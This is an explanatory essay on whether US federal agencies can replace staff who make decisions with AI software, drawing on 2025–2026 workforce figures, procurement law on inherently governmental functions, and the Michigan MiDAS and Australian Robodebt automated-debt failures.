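# Replacing human judgement with AI in the decisions of US federal agencies

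## The argument: if software can decide, fewer staff are needed

The US federal government employs about two million civilians, and many of them make decisions that bind other people, such as whether a veteran's bad back counts as a service injury, which company gets a contract for radios, or how much of a chemical a factory may release. Software has helped with this work for years. *Government by Algorithm* (2020) surveyed agencies' use of artificial intelligence (AI) well before ChatGPT appeared. It was written for the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), the federal body that studies agency procedure. The newer idea is that software can make the decisions itself, so an agency can do without many of the people who used to make them.

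### How an agency decides

*Adjudication* is an agency's decision on one person's or one firm's case. For a disability claim at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), a claims examiner requests the veteran's service and medical records, orders a medical examination if the records leave a gap, applies the department's rating rules and writes a decision that gives reasons. The veteran can appeal. The examiner's skill includes knowing the rules and noticing what a file lacks.

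*Rulemaking* is how an agency writes a regulation that binds everyone it covers. The agency usually publishes a proposal, takes public comments, answers the significant ones and publishes a final text with its reasons. Scientists and economists supply the evidence on risks and costs, and lawyers check that the statute allows the rule.

*Source selection* is the process of evaluating competing proposals for a government contract and choosing a winner. A contracting officer publishes what the agency wants and how it will judge the proposals. Engineers or other specialists assess each proposal against those criteria, and an official with authority to commit the money picks the winner. A losing bidder can protest the decision.

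In all this work the agency builds an *administrative record*, meaning the documents and reasons on which it based its decision. A court that hears a challenge reviews that record, so the agency must be able to show why it decided as it did.

### The workforce since January 2025

On his first day back in office, President Donald Trump created the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) by executive order. Despite its name, it was a temporary cost-cutting team, due to expire on July 4, 2026, according to Fox Business' *Numbers show how much Trump has slashed government workforce*. Elon Musk led it until May 2025. Within days of the inauguration, the administration emailed civilian employees, offering to keep them on full pay for some months if they agreed to resign. It then dismissed new employees and carried out mass layoffs, and its hiring plan allowed agencies one new employee for every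 four who left. By November, DOGE no longer existed as a central body, according to Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency.

In a blog post that the trade publication MeriTalk dates to November 21, Kupor put the result for 2025 at about 317,000 departures and 68,000 hires. Rozen (2025) noted that both figures were higher than the 300,000 and 50,000 he had given Reuters earlier in the year. He published them before the year ended, and later counts are higher. Pew Research Center's *Federal workforce shrank 10% in Trump's first year back in office* (2026) gives 348,219 separations and 116,912 hires from OPM's published data, and a net fall of 10.3% in the workforce. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, collected numbers from the agencies. In GAO's *Federal Agency Workforce Changes*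 (2026), 22 large agencies reported nearly 378,000 separations and about 127,000 hires, including temporary employees. The gap in hires looks too wide to be explained by the last few weeks of the year, so the counts probably use different definitions of a hire.

OPM's *Workforce Size & Composition* (2026) gives the latest total as 2,017,021 civilian employees as of September 2026. OPM's *Workforce Changes* reports a net fall of 258,108 since January 20, 2025. Both pages lack some data from the Department of War, the former Defense Department.

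Only about 24,000 of the 317,000 people who left did so involuntarily, 17,000 of them in formal reductions in force, according to Bloomberg Government's *Federal Workforce’s Toll After a Year of DOGE and Trump* (2025). OPM now counts 141,084 people who took the deferred resignation offer. Such a broad offer removes whoever accepts it, whether or not software can do their work. Still, the losses reached decision-making jobs. Pew Research Center lists 4,309 fewer tax examiners, 6,608 fewer general attorneys and 6,629 fewer contact representatives, who explain benefits to the public. Using OPM's monthly files, Haddad (2026) found in *The Federal Government Has Hired One Food Inspector This Year* that VA hired only six claims examiners between January and August 2026, compared with roughly 1,000 normally in those months. Around 2,600 examiners have left since the start of 2025.

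### The argument in four premises

In its simplest form, the argument is that if an AI system can make a decision, the agency should cut the staff who used to make it. Some officials have come close to saying this in public. FedScoop's *Nuclear agency’s top IT official* reports that the chief information officer of the National Nuclear Security Administration said in March 2026 that efficiency gains would probably let him reduce staff. Concluding that an agency should cut staff because software can decide requires four premises.

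1. The software can make the decision.
2. Making that decision is what the staff are for.
3. The money saved exceeds the cost of any added errors.
4. The law lets software make the decision.

If all four hold, an agency can cut the posts, but all four must hold for the same decision. For example, if a tool processes address changes without mistakes, that is no reason to cut the staff who judge contested disability claims.

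### What "deciding" can mean

The word "decide" covers several arrangements, which an invented claim helps to distinguish. Dana Reyes, a former Army mechanic, asks VA for compensation for hearing loss. Her file contains eight years of records from vehicle workshops, a recent hearing test, and a letter from her doctor. The doctor mistyped the year her symptoms began, so the hearing loss seems to have started after she left the Army. VA must decide whether her service caused it.

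If the software only drafts, an examiner reads the file, spots the slip, decides to grant the claim and has the software turn her notes into a letter. If the draft is bad, she loses a few minutes.

Software that *recommends* processes the file and proposes a denial that cites the doctor's letter. The denial doesn't take effect until the examiner approves it. She may compare the letter with the service records and overrule the proposal, or she may accept it because it looks tidy and forty more files are waiting.

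With software that *decides subject to review*, the denial becomes VA's decision unless a person stops it. If an examiner checks one denial in twenty during a waiting period and can stop any she finds wrong, Reyes's denial has a 95% chance of going out unread.

With software that *decides alone*, the denial takes effect at once and no employee sees it unless Reyes appeals.

Officials say there is a *human in the loop* when a person must approve an AI system's action, or can stop it, before it takes effect. FedScoop's *DOT considers taking humans out of the AI loop* describes this as a way agencies across the government manage risk. The phrase covers both software that recommends and software that decides subject to review, even though an examiner handles every file in the first case and one in twenty in the second.

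Staff cuts can turn a system that recommends into one that decides, with no change to the code. If VA halves its examiners and keeps the same caseload, each examiner has half the time per file, and recommendations that nobody has time to check become decisions in practice. An Agriculture Department technology official has called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of cuts (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). That case reverses the argument, because the staff cuts come first and become the reason to let software decide.

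Agencies also have a regulatory reason to describe a system as making recommendations. OPM advised them in August 2026 that AI output is generally not the "principal basis" of a decision when an official independently reviews the data and the reasoning before adopting the result. That keeps the output out of the White House's stricter "high-impact" category. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, objected in FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* that a tool can strongly affect an outcome and still fall outside the category. Reyes's file is an example, because the examiner signs the decision after reading a proposed denial that already treats one document as the one to believe.

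Software that drafts or recommends can *augment* an examiner, which means helping an employee who still decides. It frees only part of her day, so the agency can cut posts only by pooling the saved hours across many examiners. Software *replaces* an examiner when it does the work so that her post can be cut, and that mostly requires letting most files go unread by staff. Good results from a drafting tool are therefore weak evidence for the staff cuts that people use them to justify.

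### What would support or defeat each premise

A fair test of whether software can make the decision would give the software and trained examiners the same closed files, hide each one's answers from the other, and have senior adjudicators judge both. Agreement with past decisions is a weaker measure, since software that perfectly imitates old decisions also repeats their mistakes. The premise gains support if the software matches examiners on every kind of claim, including unusual ones, and gives the same answer when it gets the same file twice. It fails, even with a good average score, if the errors are concentrated in files like Reyes's, where a document is wrong and the remedy is to phone the doctor.

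The argument assumes that examiners' main job is making decisions. That is roughly true if they mostly weigh complete files, but if they spend most of the week chasing records, explaining letters and training newcomers, software that decides leaves most of the job undone. Records of how examiners spend their hours would help test the assumption, as would records of what happened to the rest of the work in offices that lost examiners.

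Staff also have the knowledge an agency needs to buy software sensibly and catch its faults. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* lists workforce capacity among the factors slowing AI adoption. FedScoop reports that GAO found staff cuts at the Internal Revenue Service threaten the agency's ability to benefit from AI. The supply of future experts is shrinking too. According to Pew Research Center, employees with less than two years' experience fell from 16.2% of the workforce to 10.3% in one year.

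**Does the saving exceed the cost of added errors?** This one is arithmetic, at least in outline. Let *s* be the saving per case after the agency has paid for the software and for whatever checking remains. Let *h* be the error rate of the staff, *m* the error rate of the software, and *c* the average cost of an error. Replacing the staff pays only if

*s* > (*m* − *h*) × *c*

In a hypothetical case, an agency saves $150 a claim by using software that gets 8% of claims wrong, where staff got 6% wrong. For every hundred claims, the agency saves $15,000 and makes two extra errors, so the change pays off only if an average error costs less than $7,500. Wrongly refusing someone a benefit of $700 a month for a year costs them $8,400, not including the cost of the appeal.

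If the software makes fewer errors than the staff, the right-hand side turns negative and even a small saving is enough. That possibility deserves weight. Pahlka (2024), who founded the civic technology group Code for America, told a Senate committee that in many areas of government service the status quo is "frankly not worth protecting". Software should be compared with real examiners and their real backlogs, which also harm claimants. But the Roosevelt Institute (2025) examined chatbots, transcription tools and benefits eligibility software in state and local government, and reported that such tools can lower the quality of decisions and make the work more stressful. Neither source gives the error rates that a federal agency would need for its own claims.

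The harm from an error is also easy to understate, because when an agency wrongly denies Reyes's claim, its budget shows money saved while she bears the loss. An examiner's misreading affects only the files she handles, but a fault in how software handles doctors' letters may recur in every similar file until somebody notices.

The White House told Fox Business that the smaller workforce would save taxpayers a projected $29 billion a year. But the government had spent close to $244 billion on salaries since Trump's return, 3% more than in the same period under Joe Biden, according to *Federal workforce drops to lowest level in at least a decade*, a January 2026 Reuters report carried by KSL. For much of that period, people who had accepted the resignation offer were still drawing full pay, so the spending is a poor guide to later years. Neither figure isolates the effect of AI. The federal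 chief information officer, Greg Barbaccia, told FedScoop in December 2025 that he had yet to see the "whole cloth displacement" of a person by AI or any other technology.

**Does the law let software decide?** Statutes commonly give a decision to a named officeholder, such as a department's secretary, who delegates it to employees. A statute that clearly allowed or barred delegating the decision to software, or a court ruling on the point, would support or defeat the premise that software can make that decision. The law on government contracts sets a more general limit.

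### Work that contractors may not do

The Federal Activities Inventory Reform (FAIR) Act, as quoted by the Congressional Research Service, defines an *inherently governmental function* as one "so intimately related to the public interest as to require performance" by federal employees, which rules out contractors. In 2011 the Office of Federal Procurement Policy, part of the White House budget office, issued Policy Letter 11-01 to clarify when agencies may outsource work. The letter adopted the Act's definition and added two tests, which the Congressional Research Service's *Performance of Inherently Governmental and Critical Functions* names. The "nature of the function" test is based on the kind of power involved, so commanding troops qualifies whatever the details. The "exercise of discretion" test is based on how far the work involves choosing between courses of action in a way that commits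 the government. The office also told agencies to keep enough work in federal hands to build competence and retain institutional knowledge.

The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the rulebook for government purchasing, prohibits agencies from using contracts to perform inherently governmental functions. Its examples include performing adjudicatory functions, determining agency policy, voting on a source selection board, and awarding or terminating a contract. A separate list names work that can become inherently governmental depending on how the contractor or the agency handles it, such as services related to developing regulations and help with the technical evaluation of proposals.

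The administration began rewriting the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) in 2025. *FAR Overhaul Class Deviations*, by the law firm Wiley, explains that agencies are adopting the new text through class deviations, which are agency-wide departures from the codified rules. Formal rulemaking comes afterwards. Under DoD's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 7*, defense contracting officers have used the new text since February 1, 2026.

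The *FAR Overhaul* text keeps the ban and nearly all the examples. According to a comparison by Crowell, another law firm, the old rule gave deciding "the content and application of regulations" as an example of determining agency policy, while the new one mentions only their application. The rewrite also drops a subpart that restated the budget office's policy of having government personnel perform inherently governmental work, along with rules for competitions between agency staff and contractors. Removing the word "content" does not make it lawful for a contractor to decide what a regulation requires, because the list of examples was never exhaustive, but an objector can no longer cite the clearest wording against it.

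Neither version of these provisions mentions software. They cover contracts for services, so the ban does not apply to a system that an agency's own employees build and run. It is less clear whether the ban covers a purchased system. If such a system denies Reyes's claim, one can argue that the vendor adjudicated it, because the vendor's engineers decided how the system weighs a doctor's letter. One can also argue that the system is a tool and that the official who put it to use made the decision. Under the regulation, an official must determine in writing that a planned contract includes no inherently governmental work, with emphasis on how far conditions "restrict the discretionary authority, decision-making responsibility, or accountability" of officials who use the contractor's services or work products. Drafting software easily passes this test, but software that decides alone would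 have difficulty passing it. Whether a system that recommends decisions passes depends on whether examiners have the time and standing to overrule it.

A court ruling that a function is inherently governmental on constitutional grounds would not necessarily prevent the executive branch from contracting it out, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Definitions of “Inherently Governmental Function” in Federal Procurement Law and Guidance*.

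## Two earlier systems that decided without staff: Michigan and Australia

Michigan (from 2013 to 2015) and Australia (from 2015 to 2019) let software make findings against benefit claimants with little or no checking by staff. Both systems ran on simple rules that officials had approved, not on language models, and neither belonged to a US federal agency. They make good test cases because they have ended, and courts and inquiries have since examined the records.

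### How MiDAS found fraud

In 2011, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began working with private contractors on the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, which opened to claimants in October 2013. Bridge Michigan (2021) described it as a $52 million system designed to save money by flagging fraud and removing human review from the claims process. In *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, a lawsuit by claimants, the judge in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan wrote in December 2020 that MiDAS was "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". It followed "logic trees", or chains of if-then rules.

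A fraud case usually began when a former employer objected to a claim or when MiDAS found a mismatch between a person's benefits and their wages, according to Judge Alice Batchelder's dissent in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc.*, a 2023 Sixth Circuit appeal in the same lawsuit. The wage records were quarterly, so MiDAS divided each total by 13 to get a weekly figure. Batchelder gave the example of a woman who drew benefits in January and earned $1,300 at a new job in March. MiDAS treated her as having earned $100 in every week of the quarter, which made her January benefits look improper.

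MiDAS then sent her a questionnaire, which stated that a question had come up about her eligibility but not what the agency suspected or why. One question was whether she had intentionally given false information, and the software ignored the answer "no". Another was why she believed she was entitled to benefits, with eight answers to choose from. "I needed the money" led to a finding of fraud, as did the answers that someone else had filed or certified the claim. Four other answers led to a finding that the agency had overpaid her because of a mistake. Only "Other" took the case out of automated processing, and no option let her say that she had been eligible.

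If she didn't answer within 10 days, or 14 if she used paper mail, MiDAS also found fraud. The US Department of Labor later concluded that most of the automated fraud findings were against people who hadn't replied. Fraud requires intent, and the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan noted that MiDAS wasn't programmed to determine whether anyone had meant to mislead the agency.

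For all but small sums, the agency demanded the benefits back plus a penalty of four times that amount, with interest at 1% a month. Most states charged a fraud penalty of 10% to 15%, according to a Michigan official's testimony. Patti Jo Cahoo, the lead plaintiff, got a bill for $35,475, of which $7,095 was benefits and $28,380 was penalty. A claimant had 30 days to appeal. After that, MiDAS sent a demand for payment and then had the state and federal governments hand over her tax refunds. If that didn't cover the debt, the agency took money from her wages.

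Many people never knew they had to reply. MiDAS searched back through six years of claims, so its messages went to old addresses and to online accounts that people had stopped checking. Michelle Davison, another plaintiff, phoned the agency in December 2014 and updated her address, but the agency didn't resend the questionnaire that had gone to the old one. It issued a new fraud finding less than three weeks later. She appealed late and won in 2017.

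### The checks that staff had provided

Michigan cut staff around the time it launched MiDAS. The World Socialist Web Site (2017), a partisan outlet, reported that the agency laid off 400 workers in 2013, but that figure needs confirmation from a better source. The effect on callers is better documented. The notices gave a phone number for questions, and an audit cited by Batchelder found that the agency left more than 90% of calls to it unanswered, including the last 50,000 before the audit.

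Claimants who managed to appeal went before an administrative law judge, an official who hears disputes within an agency. They often arrived without knowing what evidence the agency had, because they couldn't see the records in MiDAS and the agency kept no paper copies. According to Batchelder, the agency began writing privately to these judges with its reasons for the fraud findings, and removed some judges from fraud cases after they objected.

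The amount of human involvement became an issue in the lawsuit. In the first appeal, *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019), the Sixth Circuit worked from the allegation that no human took part in the fraud findings. Agency witnesses later testified that examiners had decided several of the plaintiffs' cases. The logs only partly supported this testimony. In Kristen Mendyk's case, the log entries for the decision were marked "batch", the system's label for an automatic step, and were recorded seconds apart between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m.

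The district court held that the plaintiffs had suffered an injury whether or not an examiner handled their files. Examiners applied the same logic trees, which required a fraud finding for anyone who hadn't replied. A person could therefore be involved at each stage without judging whether the claimant had lied. The earlier distinction between software that recommends and software that decides alone matters little if the examiner has no power to reach a different result.

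One of the contractors, the consulting firm CSG Government Solutions, had advised the agency to adopt a better design, in which MiDAS would recommend decisions and an examiner would review them. But examiners would still have needed a manager's approval to disagree with the software, though not to agree with it. CSG also urged the agency to change a culture in which staff hesitated to find fraud because the punishment seemed too harsh, even though that hesitation had probably protected some honest claimants.

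### How often the findings were wrong

The most commonly quoted error rate for Michigan's system is 93%, which the Associated Press (2017) attributed to a state review of automated findings made between October 2013 and August 2015. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017) reports that the system had flagged 53,633 cases, and that the state re-examined 22,427 of them and found no fraud in 20,965.

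That was only part of the caseload, and later results were less extreme. By May 2017 the agency had reviewed 14,454 of another 28,000 cases and overturned 6,872, or 47.5%, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). The combined error rate for the two batches is about 75%. A separate review found that 85% of the 40,195 findings made by the software alone were wrong. Batchelder noted that the 93% figure had come into question, and it shouldn't be read as the error rate for every case MiDAS handled.

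A reversal also doesn't prove that the claimant reported everything correctly. In 72% of the reversals in the second batch, the agency had averaged wages over a quarter, a practice that the Department of Labor then disallowed. The agency dropped such a case unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown, and employers often didn't. Some of those claimants may have been overpaid. Mendyk, for one, conceded that she had reported the wrong amount, but said it was an honest mistake. But the state had accused all of them of deliberate fraud and couldn't support the charge.

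MiDAS had another fault besides averaging. Records obtained by the Detroit Free Press pointed to a major problem with importing data into the system, according to Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*. As a result, MiDAS often accused people without all the information it needed.

### Who knew, and how long correction took

Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who had run the agency and later led its policy group, testified that he recommended against using the logic trees to find fraud. He said fraud findings should rest on "competent material and substantial evidence". Nobody acted on his advice. In its March 2021 ruling on whether *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC* should go to trial, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan left open which director had received it.

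By mid-2015 outsiders were complaining too. Claimants sued in April, and the state's auditor general published a critical report in June. In July Michigan Public (2015) reported on a man who had paid a lawyer with $2,000 he had set aside for taxes, and who won his appeal because there was no evidence against him. Steve Gray, who directed a legal project for unemployed workers, called the practice "robo-fraud". In August state officials were still defending the system as a way to save money and root out fraud, according to Michigan Public's *Michigan's unemployment system is an automated mess* (2015).

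The agency turned off automated fraud decisions the same month, about 22 months after the launch. The director, Sharon Moffett-Massey, said she acted because staff told her the system was finding fraud too often. She continued to argue that the practice was legal. In September a Labor Department official emailed her that a fraud determination "may not be made by an automated system". She answered that her staff had searched the rules closely and found no such limit. The department formally concluded in November that the agency had violated federal law.

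The state moved her to another job in January 2017. A month later it settled the 2015 lawsuit, *Zynda v. Arwood*, agreeing to suspend collection in the automated cases and review the findings. Michigan also passed a law against fraud findings based solely on discrepancies identified by a computer.

Getting compensation took much longer. *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, a class action that began in 2015, went to the Michigan Supreme Court twice. In 2019 the court limited the class to people from whom the state first collected money on or after March 9, 2015, as Legal News reported. That excluded people from whom the state had started collecting during the system's first 17 months. In 2022 the court held that claimants could seek damages from the state for violating their rights under Michigan's constitution, and the state agreed to pay $20 million.

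A judge gave the settlement final approval in January 2024, more than ten years after MiDAS started. About 3,200 people shared the money, according to Bridge Michigan (2024), an average of $6,250 each before legal fees. Their lawyer said each would recover more than their full losses. But the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024) puts the number of people wrongly accused at about 40,000, so only roughly one in twelve of them shared in this settlement.

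### Suing the contractors

In *Cahoo*, the claimants tried to hold the companies behind MiDAS liable as well. They sued CSG, which had advised the agency and managed the project; FAST Enterprises, which configured the software; and SAS Institute, which supplied a fraud detection program. They relied on Section 1983, a federal civil rights law that lets people sue those who violate constitutional rights while acting under state authority. The law doesn't usually cover private companies.

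In *Cahoo v. Sas Inst. Inc* (2018), trial judge David Lawson allowed the suit against the companies to proceed. He reasoned that running unemployment benefits is traditionally a job for the state alone, and that the contracts had tied the companies closely to the agency's work. After the 2019 appeal, the only remaining claim was that the plaintiffs had lost property without *due process*, meaning fair notice and a chance to respond.

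FAST and CSG argued that they had only done what the agency asked, and that the agency made all the decisions. A vendor could make the same argument about the federal ban on contracting out inherently governmental work. FAST also argued that MiDAS was not a "person" whom the law could hold responsible. In his 2021 ruling, Lawson answered by quoting the appeals court: "MiDAS did not create itself."

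Lawson found enough evidence for a jury to hold both companies responsible. CSG had recommended averaging income and had helped write the request for bids on software that could decide every type of issue "without staff intervention". FAST had built the system and had promised letter templates that met legal requirements. FAST claimed it had acted in good faith because no law then prohibited automated decisions. He rejected that defense, pointing out that Michigan law already required the agency to "designate representatives" to examine claims and determine the facts.

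In 2023 the Sixth Circuit granted the state officials, Moffett-Massey and Geskey, *qualified immunity*, which protects officials from damages unless they broke clearly established law. The court had refused to dismiss the case in 2019, when the plaintiffs alleged that MiDAS cut off benefits without warning. By 2023 the evidence showed that the four remaining plaintiffs had already stopped drawing benefits, and that the agency had sent notices and offered appeals before taking their money. No earlier case had clearly made this unlawful. The majority still agreed with Batchelder that it made no sense to let a computer program find fraud, because fraud depends on intent.

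FAST and CSG were not part of that appeal. *Contractors Settle Unemployment Fraud Algorithm Lawsuit* (Muyskens, 2024) reported that the four plaintiffs dropped their suit in January 2024. They received a total of $180,000, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *4 Michiganders falsely accused of unemployment fraud settle for $180K*, and lawyers for both companies said their clients would have won at trial. So claimants can sue the builders of such a system and get close to a trial, but no jury decided whether these builders were liable. The case also offers limited help to anyone harmed by a federal system, because Section 1983 covers people acting under state law.

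### Robodebt

Australia automated a similar check on a much larger scale. Its Department of Human Services paid welfare benefits every two weeks, based on what a person had earned in that period. It also received annual income figures from the tax office. When the two didn't match, compliance officers used to investigate, and could ask employers for payroll records. They handled about 20,000 cases a year.

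In 2015 the department began to automate this work in a scheme that Australians came to call Robodebt. By late 2016 it was sending about 20,000 letters a week. The department largely stopped collecting payroll records itself and told recipients to explain the mismatch online, which could mean finding payslips from several years earlier. If someone didn't reply or couldn't find the payslips, the software divided their annual income evenly across the year.

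An invented example shows how this created debts. Suppose the benefit is A$500 a fortnight, and the department deducts 50 cents for every dollar a person earns above A$100. Sam is out of work for the first 13 fortnights of the year, correctly reports no income, and collects the full A$500 each fortnight. Then he finds a job, stops claiming, and earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the other 13. The tax office records A$26,000 for the year, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight.

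| Each fortnight on benefits | What happened | What averaging assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Sam's earnings | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Deduction from the benefit | A$0 | A$450 |
| Benefit due | A$500 | A$50 |
| Benefit paid | A$500 | A$500 |
| Apparent overpayment | A$0 | A$450 |

Over 13 fortnights the apparent overpayment reaches A$5,850, though Sam reported everything correctly and owes nothing. If he had earned A$1,000 every fortnight, averaging would have given the right answer. The method worked for people with steady earnings but failed for casual workers, students with summer jobs and people who had moved between benefits and work. These groups include many of the people unemployment benefits are meant to help.

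In its 2015 budget, Australia's federal government promised to save A$1.7 billion over five years through a package of welfare measures that included the scheme. Saving that much depended on processing far more cases than officers could investigate, and the software could do this only because it did not find out what people had earned in each fortnight.

Officials had reason to know that this was unlawful. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023. It found that lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, had warned in late 2014 that averaging in this way didn't fit the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet in 2015 left out the warning. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt.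 The government neither appealed nor changed the scheme. Because the tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level, other recipients could not rely on his reasoning.

In November 2019, the government conceded a test case that a recipient named Deanna Amato had brought in the Federal Court. It promised refunds the following May. In 2021, Justice Bernard Murphy approved a class action settlement of A$112 million. According to Murphy, the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million of it. The government returned that money and cancelled the remaining debts.

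Holmes called the scheme "crude and cruel" and concluded that it was neither fair nor legal. Her witnesses included the mothers of two young men who had died by suicide after the department pursued them for debts. The inquiry also uncovered evidence about what officials had known, which led the claimants to seek more compensation. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million, subject to the court's approval. Including the 2021 settlement, a scheme meant to save A$1.7 billion would then have cost the government A$587 million on top of the refunds.

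### Which premises failed

Both systems broke the law. Australian law based benefits on what a person earned in each fortnight, and Michigan law required an agency representative to examine the claim. These cases show that an agency can run an unlawful system for years after its own lawyers have raised doubts. A legislature can change such laws, so the illegality alone is not enough reason to reject automated decisions.

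The premise that the software could make the decision also failed, because in both systems the software correctly applied a rule that tested the wrong thing. Under Michigan law, the decision depended on whether a person had lied to get money, but the logic trees mostly tested whether they had answered a letter. Australian officials used a person's average earnings for the year in place of their actual earnings in a given fortnight.

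A current language model could read a claimant's explanation or a scanned payslip, which MiDAS could not, and that might have helped many people who replied to the questionnaire. It would have done little for those who never saw it. No model can work out Sam's fortnightly pay from an annual total, because the total doesn't show how the pay was spread over the year. Somebody has to get the payroll records from employers, who don't always cooperate.

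That was much of what the staff had been doing, so the premise that they were there mainly to make decisions was also wrong. Australian officers had obtained the evidence each decision depended on. Michigan's staff should have been answering the phone, and some had been unwilling to call a person a fraud on weak evidence. A count of decisions per employee would not measure any of this work.

The refunds and settlements show that Australia's system failed financially. Michigan's accounts looked good for longer. Lawson's 2018 opinion records the plaintiffs' allegation that an agency fund grew by about $152 million between late 2012 and October 2016. Penalties from false accusations increased the agency's income, just as false debts in Australia counted toward the promised savings. The earlier formula for weighing savings against errors treats a mistake as a cost, but mistakes first appeared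 as gains in both governments' budgets, so an agency watching only its budget would have had no reason to stop.

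## What agencies and vendors say, and what they gain from cutting staff

Federal officials have made their clearest public statements about AI and jobs at conferences, and most of the speakers run technology offices. They know the tools well, but they generally don't manage the people who judge claims or inspect companies. Their remarks are good evidence of what agencies want from AI and weaker evidence of what it can do.

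### Officials who expect software to replace people

James Wolff is chief information officer of the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department that maintains US nuclear weapons. At the Energy, Infrastructure and Environment Summit in March 2026, he said AI made the agency's work better and faster, so it could probably reduce the number of people supporting the mission. "Nobody wants to hear that, but I will absolutely do that," he said, citing cost. A year earlier, GAO had recommended that the agency assess how reforms would affect its workforce. GAO told FedScoop, a trade publication on government technology, that the recommendation was still open, so Wolff was committing to cuts before the agency had finished studying their effects. On another panel that day, Beckie Koonge, assistant chief information officer at the National Weather Service, said it would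 be irresponsible to tell employees that nobody would lose their job.

Ankur Saini, chief product and technology officer for several Transportation Department units, wants AI agents to take over low-risk tasks at the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration, such as asking trucking companies for documents. AI agents are software that carries out a series of steps without waiting for instructions at each one. The agency, which regulates trucking companies, handles about 500,000 inspections a year in an industry with around 7 million drivers, and it believes many fraudulent companies escape notice. At a technology conference in Arlington, Virginia, in May 2026, Saini said he saw no option but "for the human to get out of the loop", because otherwise a person would always be the limiting factor.

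FedScoop reported that Saini also set limits, saying that the government has to be able to explain its decisions and that agencies can hand "benign decisions" to AI without handing over all their work. Whether a decision is benign depends partly on what happens when a company doesn't reply. In Michigan, MiDAS also started by sending people a request for information, and it then treated a failure to reply as fraud. The trucking agency could have an inspector phone the company instead, but that would involve a person again.

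Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager and security lead at the Agriculture Department, called a human in the loop "untenable" at FedInsider's Innovation Summit in Washington. Because of cuts to staff and contract support, he said, the department would have to let AI tools "do the work, and then report back to us". He was talking about tools that run and protect computer networks. According to Will's report, he wanted agents to have "minimal privileges, minimal role", and would let them run without a person only after careful analysis of the risks. His remark is therefore poor support for letting software decide who gets food assistance. Kevin Walsh, who leads an IT and cybersecurity team at GAO, told the same audience that the government was "over its skis" and lacked the ability to understand what the technology was doing.

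Only the Energy Department's example concerns a system already in use. According to its public list of AI uses, the department has used software from the company Dataminr since January 2025 to gather information about incidents near nuclear and other department sites and speed up emergency reporting. The department writes that the AI is "in place of a large team that would be required" for coding and development, which suggests a team it would otherwise have had to hire. In FedScoop's *Energy Department offloads some emergency operations to AI*, Georgetown University professor Stephen Weymouth also interprets the tool as a substitute for employees who would have built and staffed a similar system. The example therefore supports buying software over building it, but doesn't show that software did the job of anyone the department dismissed. The department listed no measures for managing the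 tool's risks, although a missed alert near a nuclear site could have very serious consequences.

### Officials who say people will stay

Other officials have rejected replacement. "We are never going to replace humans," said Tiffany Swygert, acting deputy director of the technology office at the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, which runs the Medicare health insurance program for older Americans. She said the work was too complex. Melody Bell, acting director of the business center for the Energy Department's nuclear cleanup program, said at the same conference where Saini spoke that her office would always keep a human involved. At the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's AI symposium in March 2026, the commission's chief data officer, Basia Sall, said AI was augmenting staff and not replacing expertise.

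These assurances are no better evidence than Wolff's prediction, because technology officials have good reason to calm their colleagues. Brookings' *How DOGE's modernization mission may have inadvertently undermined federal AI adoption* argues that by tying AI to workforce cuts, DOGE led employees to see the tools as a threat to their jobs. Some in key positions may have dragged their feet as a result. Promising that nobody will be replaced therefore helps an agency get staff to use its tools, whatever it later decides about headcount. An acting official also can't promise "never" on behalf of her successors.

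Federal chief information officer Greg Barbaccia made a narrower claim, that he had yet to see technology displace a whole person. That can be true even if an agency loses posts. If a tool takes over a fifth of the work of each of five examiners and one of them resigns, the agency can leave her post empty, even though the software never did her whole job. Most people who left the government in 2025 resigned or retired, so this kind of replacement would be hard to spot.

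### The reasons officials give

Speed is the benefit the public can see most easily. FedScoop reported that Richelle Gibson, a deputy director at VA, told a panel the department now makes decisions "on simple things within hours". A veteran who waits hours instead of months for a benefit is better off if the decision is right. The case for speed is weaker for denials, because a wrong denial can lead to a slow appeal. Gibson was also describing only simple decisions, which probably took examiners less time to begin with.

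A backlog is a related reason to use AI, but it can also be a reason to hire. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) lost thousands of employees in 2025. According to GAO's *2025 Tax Filing* (2026), staff losses threaten the agency's ability to reduce its backlog of taxpayer correspondence. Software that answers routine letters could help, and so could more employees.

Saini's point that fraud goes unnoticed because there are too few staff is harder to dismiss. Even if the trucking agency doubled its inspections, it would still carry out only one for every seven drivers. Software could check every company's paperwork. But finding more suspicious companies creates more work for the people who have to establish whether each one broke the rules. If the agency doesn't have those people, it must either ignore the extra alerts or act on suspicion alone, as Michigan did.

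Few of these officials mentioned consistency, although it is a serious argument for software. Two examiners can read the same file differently, and a claimant's result shouldn't depend on which examiner reads it. Fixed rules remove that kind of variation, but they can also repeat the same mistake in thousands of cases, as they did in MiDAS. Newer systems may not stay consistent. GAO warns of "model drift", in which a system becomes less reliable as it ages, so an agency has to keep testing a tool that worked well when it was bought.

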